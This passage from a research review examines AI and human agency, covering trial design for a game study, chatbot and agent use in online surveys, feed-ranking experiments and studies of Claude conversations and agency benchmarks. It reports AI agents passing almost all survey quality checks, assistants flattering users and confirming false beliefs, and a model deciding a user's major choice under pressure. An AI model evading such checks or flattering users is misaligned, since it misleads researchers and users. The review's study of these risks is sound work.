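| One comparison, d = 0.20 | 393 |
| Two main comparisons, each with a 2.5 per cent threshold | 475 |
| Pretest scores correlate at 0.6 with final scores | 304 |
| A fifth of participants leave before session 5 | 380 |

The pretest explains some of the differences between players, which reduces the number of players needed by the square of its correlation with the outcome (0.6² = 36 per cent). With three groups, the trial needs about 1,140 players. If a pilot study found a correlation of only 0.4, the trial would need about 1,500.

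Recruiting extra people replaces those who leave but doesn't remove the bias their leaving can cause. If weak players without help get discouraged and quit, the remaining controls will be unusually good, and the adviser will look more harmful than it is. Exclusion rules can also bias the comparison. The puzzle experiment dropped 26 of its 150 participants. It dropped eight of them because their own account of their AI use didn't match the logs, a rule that could hardly apply to people who had no AI. Island pays a bonus for finishing and invites everyone to the final sessions, even those who missed earlier ones. It also compares the pretest scores of those who leave each group.

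An experiment can also use a smaller sample if it tests people where the effect should be largest. For *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a chess study, simulations predicted that one kind of advice would beat another by only 0.3 to 2.5 per cent, so a test on ordinary positions could have taken tens of thousands of games. The researchers instead chose positions where they expected large differences. Island could start its final games at points where planning matters most, but the result would overstate the loss in ordinary play.

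### Participants who bring their own AI

Anyone playing Island at home can secretly ask a chatbot for help, as some control participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot. People who lose the adviser in session 5 may also replace it with a chatbot of their own, which would hide any loss of agency.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of the submissions, although 68 per cent of the people had used it at least once. The researchers couldn't see whether other chatbots had helped, and most of these people also used them.

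Single studies have found higher rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the share of Prolific participants who outsourced answers at about 9 per cent. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures are compatible with the 1 per cent, because AI use can be common in some tasks and rare overall. Island is probably at the higher end, since Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in studies that took longer and paid better. In simulations, cheating by 9 per cent of participants shrank effects by 10 per cent and raised the sample needed by up to 30 per cent. A 30 per cent increase would take Island from 380 people per group to almost 500.

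Software agents that complete whole studies by themselves are a different threat, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood*. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard quality checks, which shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many are taking part in studies. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and flagged at most 1 per cent as agents on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where it flagged 11 to 16 per cent. Prolific funded that study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the company's detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

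*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), a study with published tests, supports much the same conclusion. On Prolific, 6 per cent of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person, a difference that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, 41 per cent failed at least one.

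Their best test examined how people type, which is little use in a game where players mostly click. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for written answers doesn't check. Researchers can also look at how someone works through a task. According to *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), this distinguishes people from agents on many tasks where their scores are similar. But such patterns are easy to overinterpret. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested that response times revealed bots in its data, but the researchers later accepted that the patterns didn't show this. Someone who asks a chatbot for one number and then clicks as usual would be even harder to detect than a bot.

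Preventing AI use is easier but imperfect. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from 4 people in 50 to none, though this could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell, but 29 per cent of participants gave useless answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) suggests presenting instructions as pictures or video, but some chatbots can read screenshots.

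Screening people before the trial starts is more promising. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only those who gave good data. Island can screen people in session 1 and assign groups afterwards, so the screening affects every group equally. Screening could remove much of the problem, because 5 per cent of the people Sehgal and colleagues observed made 64 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions.

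Island also brings a random subset of each group into a laboratory for session 5. If the groups differ more there than at home, secret AI use is probably hiding some of the loss.

### Consent, deception and weakened skills

A trial designed to measure loss of skill may also cause it. Liu and colleagues told participants that they were studying how "learning interventions can improve learning outcomes", and their ethics statement says that the tasks posed no risk of harm. That is reasonable for a 13-minute session on fractions. In a nine-week trial, researchers should treat loss of skill as a possible harm and mention it in the consent form.

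An invented game limits that harm because nobody needs to be good at it outside the experiment, although a habit of giving up early could spread to other tasks. After session 6, Island offers everyone a strategy guide and free practice games so people who learned less can catch up.

The consent form also says that help may stop without notice and that the adviser may make mistakes, so the planted errors in the last game are not a lie. The warning may make players more careful than they would be with an everyday assistant, so the trial may underestimate over-reliance. But every group reads the same warning, so the comparison between groups is still fair. Players who follow a planted error get back the bonus it cost them.

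Checking for secret AI use can intrude on participants' privacy and wrongly flag honest people. Xu and Malkin told participants that the study would record what they typed and clicked, and paid everyone, including those they suspected. Island does the same, because detection tests make mistakes. At the 2.4 per cent false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues found among people they had watched in person, the tests would wrongly flag about 27 of 1,140 honest players. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive content.

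At the end, researchers tell participants which advice was wrong, what the trial was testing and how to withdraw their data. This debriefing may not undo every effect. In the experiments on slanted autocomplete, people's opinions stayed shifted even after researchers told them about the bias. The adviser's planted mistakes therefore concern only the island's invented rules, not real farming or forests.

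## Do laboratory results carry over to social media?

Players of a game like Island know they have an adviser and what it is for. People who open TikTok or Facebook also get suggestions from an AI, but these come in an endless feed that starts before they ask for anything. Laboratory participants say the same things about a feed's controls as users of real apps do. A field experiment also shows that many people use social media more than they want to, partly out of habit. The evidence that feeds narrow people's views is much weaker, and the main experiments do not test the full feedback loop.

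### How a feed chooses what to show

A platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so a ranking algorithm puts them in order. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that these algorithms mostly choose posts they predict will produce views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. In a simplified version, the software estimates the probability of each possible response a person could have to a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 5, and the software has two posts to offer Ruth.

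| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 + (5 × 0.02) = 0.40 |
| A stranger's rant about tenants | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 + (5 × 0.12) = 0.70 |

The software ranks the rant first. If Ruth replies, it will predict more comments from her on similar posts and rank those posts higher next time. The score doesn't measure whether she wanted to spend her evening arguing with a stranger.

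Agency loss looks different on social media, because a feed rarely gives people a wrong answer to accept. Ruth loses agency if she opens the app to message a friend and is still scrolling 40 minutes later, or if the feed hides things she would have wanted to see. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) argue that YouTube's algorithm is good at finding the video a person is most likely to watch, but doesn't account for what the person most wants to do, which may be to go to bed.

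Time spent is a poor measure of lost agency, because good films also keep people watching. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, suggest a better test. A feature is engaging if people would willingly allow themselves more of it in future, and addictive if they would choose in advance to do without it but use it anyway. The test judges people's use against their own plans, not a researcher's view of how they should spend their time. The distinction also matters in court, where Los Angeles jurors decided in March 2026 that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages.

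### From a chess mirror to a feed

*In the Mirror* proposes playing chess against an AI model of oneself as a simplified version of this feedback loop, but lists important differences between such a model and a social media feed.

| | Chess mirror | Social media feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Players know that the opponent is trying to win | Users may not realise that the feed is built for engagement |
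| Consent | Players choose to face the mirror | Users don't actively choose the algorithm |
| Setting | The rules never change | New content arrives constantly |
| What may narrow | Strategy | Worldview |

A chess player who keeps falling into the same trap can work out why, because she knows what her opponent wants. Social media users know less about what their feed is designed to do, and people rarely noticed the hidden aim of the chatbot that steered them towards sponsored books. A chess experiment could therefore underestimate how much a feed influences people.

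Social media users have some choice about taking part, as volunteers in an experiment do, since X (formerly Twitter) lets them switch to a chronological feed. But leaving a platform can mean losing touch with people, whereas a volunteer can stop playing chess without losing anything. Allcott and colleagues describe research suggesting that some users would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it because everyone else does.

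Social media content changes over time, which makes it harder to identify why a user's choices narrow. Chess doesn't change, so the game itself can't explain why a player's openings narrow. But if a social media user reads only about politics in October, the cause may be their feed or an approaching election. Researchers would need a control group that used the same platform in the same weeks.

The last difference in the table is the hardest to overcome. Researchers can use a chess engine to check whether a player with fewer strategies has become worse or just more selective, but they have no comparable way to rate a worldview. Narrower reading isn't necessarily harmful, since it can result from giving up conspiracy theories. If the mirror experiment found what its designers predict, it would show that such a loop can change people's choices, but not how much a feed changes them or whether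 the change is harmful.

### Feeds in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by bringing a real feed into the laboratory. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested autoplay and infinite scrolling, two features that keep people on TikTok. Their browser extension could keep each video paused until the viewer pressed play. It could also divide the feed into pages, so viewers had to ask for more after a fixed number of videos.

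Twenty people aged 21 to 28 used their own TikTok accounts on a tablet and tried all four combinations. A researcher interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes. Participants then guessed how long it had lasted and completed the Sense of Agency Scale.

| Version of TikTok | Felt agency | Average overestimate of time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.56 | 271 |
| Pages | 4.75 | 277 |
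| Play button | 5.25 | 200 |
| Pages and play button | 5.20 | 187 |

The play button raised felt agency by about three quarters of a standard deviation, while pages made no reliable difference. But participants could see what had changed, and pressing play is a small act of control, so part of the increase may come from participants describing the interface.

The time result is much less certain. People's errors varied so widely that the 71-second improvement with the play button is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The result is also hard to interpret because people absorbed in something enjoyable usually underestimate how much time has passed, but these participants overestimated it. Monge Roffarello and De Luca suggest that a rapid series of unrelated videos keeps the mind busy without absorbing it. They used time judgements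 because intentional binding needs a distinct action and outcome, which continuous scrolling doesn't provide. But a guess about the length of a session is even less closely related to control than intentional binding is.

The experiment can't show whether a play button helps people stop when they want to, because the researcher ended every session. Participants generally preferred pages to the play button, and one explained that they opened TikTok to be carried along.

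People who use YouTube in everyday life also associate autoplay with a loss of control. Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 American users which three things about the mobile app made them feel most in control of their time and which three made them feel least in control.

| Feature | Times mentioned | Mentions as reducing control (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations | 128 | 77 |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98 |
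| Playlists | 39 | 0 |
| Search | 36 | 33 |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0 |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87 |

Automatic playback can't be the whole problem, because playlists also play one video after another and nobody said that they reduced control. With a playlist, the viewer has decided in advance what comes next and where it ends. TikTok's play button may help for a similar reason, by giving people a moment to decide. A feed that let people queue five videos and then stopped might work as well and annoy them less.

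Better predictions won't necessarily keep people in control either. Every comment about irrelevant recommendations described a loss of control, but so did 53 per cent of comments about relevant ones, often because people had watched "just one more" and regretted it.

These answers show which features people blame, but people can be wrong about causes. For example, people credited their own willpower for feeling in control in 28 comments, but blamed a lack of willpower for losing control in only one. Still, the survey and the TikTok experiment have different weaknesses, so their agreement about autoplay is a reason to think this laboratory finding holds in ordinary use. Neither study shows that removing autoplay would reduce unplanned viewing.

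Lukoff and colleagues also held design sessions with 13 YouTube users, who wanted more control when they had a specific purpose, such as cooking a recipe, but were happy to leave control to YouTube when they wanted to relax. Researchers who don't ask people why they opened the app would average these cases together, and might count relaxation that people enjoyed as a loss of agency.

### What a person could get a feed to show

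A person can feel in control of a feed without being able to change what it offers. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, measure that ability with "reachability". An item is reachable if the person could get the system to recommend it by changing their own ratings. A person's "recourse" is the share of unseen items that they can reach.

Suppose a system scores each film on how much comedy and drama it contains. From Ruth's past ratings, it estimates her taste as 2 for comedy and 1 for drama. For each film she hasn't seen, it multiplies her number for each genre by the film's score for that genre and adds the results. It then recommends the film with the highest total.

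| Film | Comedy | Drama | Ruth's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farce | 5 | 0 | (5 × 2) + (0 × 1) = 10 |
| Tragedy | 0 | 5 | (0 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 5 |
| Bittersweet film | 2 | 2 | (2 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 6 |

Ruth can change her tastes in the system's records by rating old films differently, but she can't make the bittersweet film rank first while her recorded tastes for comedy and drama are both positive. If those tastes are c for comedy and d for drama, the farce scores 5c, the tragedy 5d and the bittersweet film 2c + 2d. The farce and the tragedy average 2.5c + 2.5d, so at least one of them always scores higher than the bittersweet film. The bittersweet film is therefore unreachable until she has watched one of the others, even though she might love it. If the system recommended two films at a time, she would see it straight away.

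Dean and colleagues checked 10,681 films in systems trained on about 10 million real ratings. In the simplest system, which described each film with 16 numbers, they could confirm that about 60 per cent of the films were reachable by at least some users who had seen fewer than 100 films. In the most complex systems, the figure was about 99 per cent. These are minimum figures, because the check covers only one set of tastes for each film and can miss others that would work. Films that failed the check tended to be less popular. Dean and colleagues point out that a film that is never recommended will collect few ratings, which could keep it out of reach when the system next learns from its users.

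Like empowerment, reachability concerns what people could do, but an item can be reachable in theory and still take unreasonable effort to reach. Dean and colleagues measure this effort by how far a person's ratings would have to depart from their real or predicted ones. Some of the YouTube users surveyed by Lukoff and colleagues similarly misreported their interest, marking tempting videos as "Not interested" to see fewer of them. However, Dean and colleagues' calculations cover fairly simple systems that learn from ratings, whereas modern feeds learn from what people watch and click.

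Researchers can test reachability on a commercial feed from outside, using automated accounts. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which accounts copied the browsing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the earlier extremist viewing. That suggests people can escape a narrow feed if they change what they watch, but automated accounts lack the habits and tastes that might pull a person back.

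### How much people would rather not scroll

People may know how to leave a feed and still stay longer than they intended. Allcott and colleagues measured this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

Some participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Cutting back for a while had made it easier to keep their use down, which is a sign of habit.

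The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The tool was optional, and 89 per cent used it. Across the whole group given the tool, app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People have little reason to pay for a restriction on themselves unless they expect to break their own plans.

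Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the reduction produced by the limits. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people would behave without self-control problems. The reduction comes directly from the experiment, but it probably understates the problem because some participants could override their limits.

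Individual effects vary widely around the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A laboratory study with 20 people could easily include only two or three from the most affected group.

The participants were volunteers who had answered Facebook advertisements during the pandemic. The researchers guided them through setting limits, so the tool alone would probably have had less effect. Short videos have also become far more common since then. But weighting the results to match the American population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

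This is strong evidence that overuse and habit exist outside the laboratory. It doesn't show how much of either comes from AI, because participants cut back on whole apps, including messages from friends. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers would have to change only the order of posts.

### Slanted recommendations and reordered feeds

A feed can narrow someone's worldview through a feedback loop only if their choices change what the feed shows, what it shows changes what they watch, and what they watch changes what they think and choose next. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the middle of this process with 8,883 people on a website that looked like YouTube.

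In three of the four experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. In one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video, while the other group's lists were evenly balanced. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

Slanted lists changed what people watched. The liberal share of the videos they chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Their opinions hardly changed, except in two groups in the third experiment, whose views became 0.03 and 0.05 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1.

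However, a difference of 12 points over four choices means that the slanted lists led even the conservatives to choose only about half a video more from their own side, on average, so a large change of opinion would have been surprising. The fourth experiment increased people's exposure by assigning them a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

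These results are good evidence against the idea that one evening of recommendations radicalises most people. They are little help in judging the effects of a feedback loop, because the website didn't learn from individual users and nobody kept using it for months.

Other researchers have changed people's real feeds, using browser extensions that reorder posts before they appear. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X for a week with 1,256 people during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

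People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About 74 per cent of all participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. As in the laboratory experiments with slanted autocomplete, people's attitudes shifted without most of them noticing any influence. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief.

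According to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, the result on X may have been stronger because hostility matters more than political slant, and the effect may have been unusually large because it was election season and the participants already saw a lot of political content.

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer trial, in which 9,386 people used Facebook, X and Reddit for six months with either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. These promoted, for example, news or posts likely to appeal to both sides. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and they changed the time people spent on each platform by less than half a minute a day.

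The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Six months of changed feeds had no larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The two trials changed feeds in different ways, but comparing them gives no sign that small influences keep adding up, as they did in Mitelut and colleagues' simulations. However, the extension worked only on computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feed on their phones.

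The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from an experiment in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University's *Does X’s algorithm push politics right?* Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, but had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

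Switching the algorithm off had little effect, probably because people had followed conservative activists the algorithm had shown them and kept seeing those accounts in the chronological feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

The result also suggests that withdrawal tests can miss lasting changes. If an AI has already changed whom people follow, what they know or what they want, taking it away doesn't make them like people who never had it. Comparing current users with recent former users could then show no difference even if both groups had changed.

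However, a change of opinion is not necessarily a loss of agency. These users chose which accounts to follow and may have found them informative, but they didn't choose the mix of accounts on offer. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and pushed traditional news outlets down the feed.

A change of opinion also doesn't show that someone's worldview has narrowed. Ruth could become more conservative while reading a wider range of views than before, or keep all her opinions while her feed gradually drops everyone who disagrees with her. The main results of these trials are about people's attitudes, so they can't show whether feeds reduce the range of ideas people see.

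Simulations suggest that feedback loops could have larger effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on a model that takes some of its parameters from experiments on people. Realistic parameters make a simulation more credible, but they don't show that real users would keep responding the same way for months.

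### Following the same people from the laboratory to their phones

To test whether a laboratory result carries over to social media, researchers need to make the same change and take the same measurements in both settings. Suppose they test TikTok's play button on 800 people in a laboratory and then add it to the phones of a random half for two months. On some days, they message people as they open the app to ask how long they plan to stay, and the next day they ask whether people regret the time they spent. If people with the button stay 12 minutes a day longer than planned and the others stay 20 minutes longer, the button reduces unplanned use by 8 minutes a day. Researchers could also check whether the people who felt most in control with the button in the laboratory are later the most likely to keep to their plans. If they aren't, how much agency people feel in a short session is a poor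 guide to their control in daily life.

Asking people about their plans may help them follow through. Researchers could measure this effect by asking only some participants about their plans and comparing how long the two groups use the app.

To test a feedback loop, researchers need to control what the algorithm learns. One group's feed could keep learning from their behaviour, while another's could rank new posts using only what it had learned about them before the trial. A third group could get a feed trained on someone else's choices, like chess players facing another person's mirror. If the first group's reading narrows more than the second's, continued learning is the cause. Researchers should record the range of sources and opinions people see, the range they could reach by changing their behaviour, and the range they would like to see, since some people may want a narrower feed.

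The trial should also include people who are new to the platform, because the experiment on X suggests that an algorithm can keep influencing people after they stop using it. Afterwards, everyone could switch to the same chronological feed for a few months. Any remaining differences would show what the loop had changed in people or in which accounts they followed.

Such a trial would need more than 17,000 people per group to detect an effect as small as 0.03, according to the formula used to plan Island. Liu, Hu and colleagues had trouble recruiting even a few thousand suitable people for half-hour sessions. A trial this large is realistic only if a platform runs it or gives independent researchers access, which Allcott and colleagues want governments to consider requiring.

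Even then, assigning feeds to individuals could miss part of the effect. If Ruth's feed makes her post more angry messages, her friends in both groups will see them, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Researchers could assign whole circles of friends to the same feed instead, but people in the same circle tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need still more participants.

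## Do laboratory results carry over to chatbots and work?

Everyday chatbots resemble the assistants in laboratory experiments more closely than feeds do, because people ask them for help and read the answers. But someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year may behave differently from a volunteer who uses one for half an hour. Studies of ordinary use support the laboratory findings that people like flattery and that help can leave them worse at working alone. They also suggest that people rework AI answers more than we would expect from the experiments. Few of these studies compare users with people who had no AI, so most can't show that AI caused what they found.

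### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. They looked for it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first set aside those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

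Potential means only that distortion could happen. Someone who regularly hands important decisions to Claude by asking "what should I do" would count as having moderate potential for distorted actions, even if all the advice suited them. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also checked the conversation for evidence of actual disempowerment, such as the user regretting a message that Claude had drafted or acting on a false belief that Claude had confirmed.

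| What the model looked for | How often it found it |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076 per cent (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Beliefs actually distorted | 0.048 per cent (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Actions actually distorted | 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600) |
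| Value judgements actually distorted | None found |

Vulnerability here means circumstances such as bereavement, abuse or a mental health crisis. Conversations with vulnerable users had higher rates of both potential and actual disempowerment, though vulnerability isn't itself disempowerment.

Rates also varied widely by subject. Counting both moderate and severe ratings, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone like Ruth, who mostly uses her assistant for difficult messages.

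Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people may regret something without telling Claude. But mistakes by the rating model could also make the figures too high. Wrongly flagging 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce all of the 0.048 per cent for distorted beliefs. In a check against human ratings, the model was within one level over 95 per cent of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that wasn't severe.

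Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know they were false. Conversations in which users had actually taken distorted actions often included expressions of regret, and got a lower share of thumbs up than average.

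These ratings are consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted a flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the conversations, Claude's potential to distort beliefs came mostly from validating what users already thought and only rarely from inventing facts, which suggests that flattery also matters outside the laboratory. However, people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply. In the decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the more flattering chatbot was slightly less popular.

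User approval matters because companies train assistants partly on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will favour, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Picking the replies that this model scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering. Training on preferences therefore may not cause disempowering replies, but it doesn't reliably prevent them.

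Transcripts don't show what people do after a conversation. A user might send an apology that Claude wrote, decide a week later that they never meant it, and not mention this to Claude. The analysis treated each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow people across conversations. It also had no counterfactual. Someone who leaves a conversation convinced that the neighbours are spying on them might have been just as convinced without it. A randomised flattery experiment can test whether the conversation made a difference.

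### Who leads the conversation

A second analysis of Claude conversations is more reassuring. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, using data from Anthropic. An AI model rated each conversation on a five-level scale, from the AI acting alone to the human in complete control. In 72 per cent, the human led and the AI assisted. In 18 per cent, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input, most often on tasks such as making presentation slides.

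Users also reworked what Claude gave them more often than they used it unchanged. They used it unchanged in 21 per cent of conversations about trivial, reversible tasks, but in only 13 per cent of those with the highest stakes, such as legal contracts. When a conversation ran into trouble, users tried to fix it 79 per cent of the time, for example by correcting Claude or supplying missing information.

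This doesn't necessarily contradict Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people who opened the chat usually followed its wrong answers, because people can rework a text without checking it. Ruth could rewrite Claude's letter to her landlord in her own words and keep its mistake about tenancy law. The conversation data don't identify Claude's errors, so they can't be used to measure how often users accepted them.

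In both studies, people did take more care when they had a reason to. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode twice as many wrong answers when they had incentives and feedback, and Claude's users copied less as the stakes rose. The pattern was less clear at the highest stakes, where users reworked Claude's output in 52 per cent of conversations, compared with 60 per cent one level below, and more of them asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens oversight where it matters most, though asking for an explanation can also be a way of checking.

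The ratings themselves may be inaccurate. The researchers compared the AI's labels with their own on ten conversations for each feature, and at first the two matched only 56 per cent of the time. They then revised the instructions until the labels matched on all of those conversations. Because they revised the instructions to fit these conversations, the final agreement doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new ones.

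A person can also lead a conversation without judging for themselves. The AI took the lead in only 4.9 per cent of conversations seeking personal medical guidance, yet Sharma and colleagues found that healthcare was among the subjects with the most potential for disempowerment. Both findings can be right because a person who directs the conversation may still adopt the AI's judgement, as Ruth would if she asked a chatbot whether her sister behaved badly, pressed it for details and accepted its verdict.

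### Testing the assistant instead of the person

Another approach is to test how assistants behave when a user's agency is at stake. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for six behaviours and 20 models that are now old. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers used automated scoring and grouping to choose 500 good and varied ones. Each assistant answered every message once, and OpenAI's o3 model graded the replies.

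| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, above money | 41.6 |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 30.7 |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7 |
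| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, for example as a partner or financial adviser | 37.2 |

Every reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out why a number kept falling, but asked not to be given a direct explanation. One assistant explained it anyway. It lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for suggesting no way to continue learning. These deductions added up to 18, so it scored 0, the minimum. Another assistant, which suggested a small experiment and asked what the student noticed, scored 10.

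No company's models did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, because they tended to steer users away from odd values the users held. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user, and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5 per cent.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) adapted these criteria to test ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7 per cent of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8 per cent. These figures can't be used to measure progress since 2025, because the tests differ. The newer tests are graded pass or fail and use conversations of up to six turns, in which a simulated user keeps pushing the assistant to fail.

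Longer conversations can reveal failures that a single reply would not. In another of the ImpactBench tests, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help deciding whether to move for a job. The model first offered a way to compare the options. When the user got frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." But the simulated users were designed to apply pressure, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use.

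People also disagree about which replies support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. Agreement between each person's grades and the average of the others' was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the model's grades and the human average was 0.58 overall, but 0.29 on how well replies encouraged learning.

A reply isn't evidence that a user kept any agency, even if everyone considers it supportive. Asking Ruth only whether to apologise briefly or at length steers her towards apologising, but it could get credit as a clarifying question. A user can also ignore good guidance, or ask for a direct answer and then check it carefully. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that passing an agency test doesn't show that a chatbot makes users more autonomous.

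Experiments on people provide some support for one of the six behaviours. In the Turkish trial, pupils whose assistant gave hints did better in a later exam than those with an ordinary assistant. Researchers could test the other behaviours in the same way, by randomly giving people assistants with high or low scores and measuring what the people can do afterwards. If the scores didn't predict any difference, they would describe little more than how the assistant behaves.

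### Weeks of chatbot use

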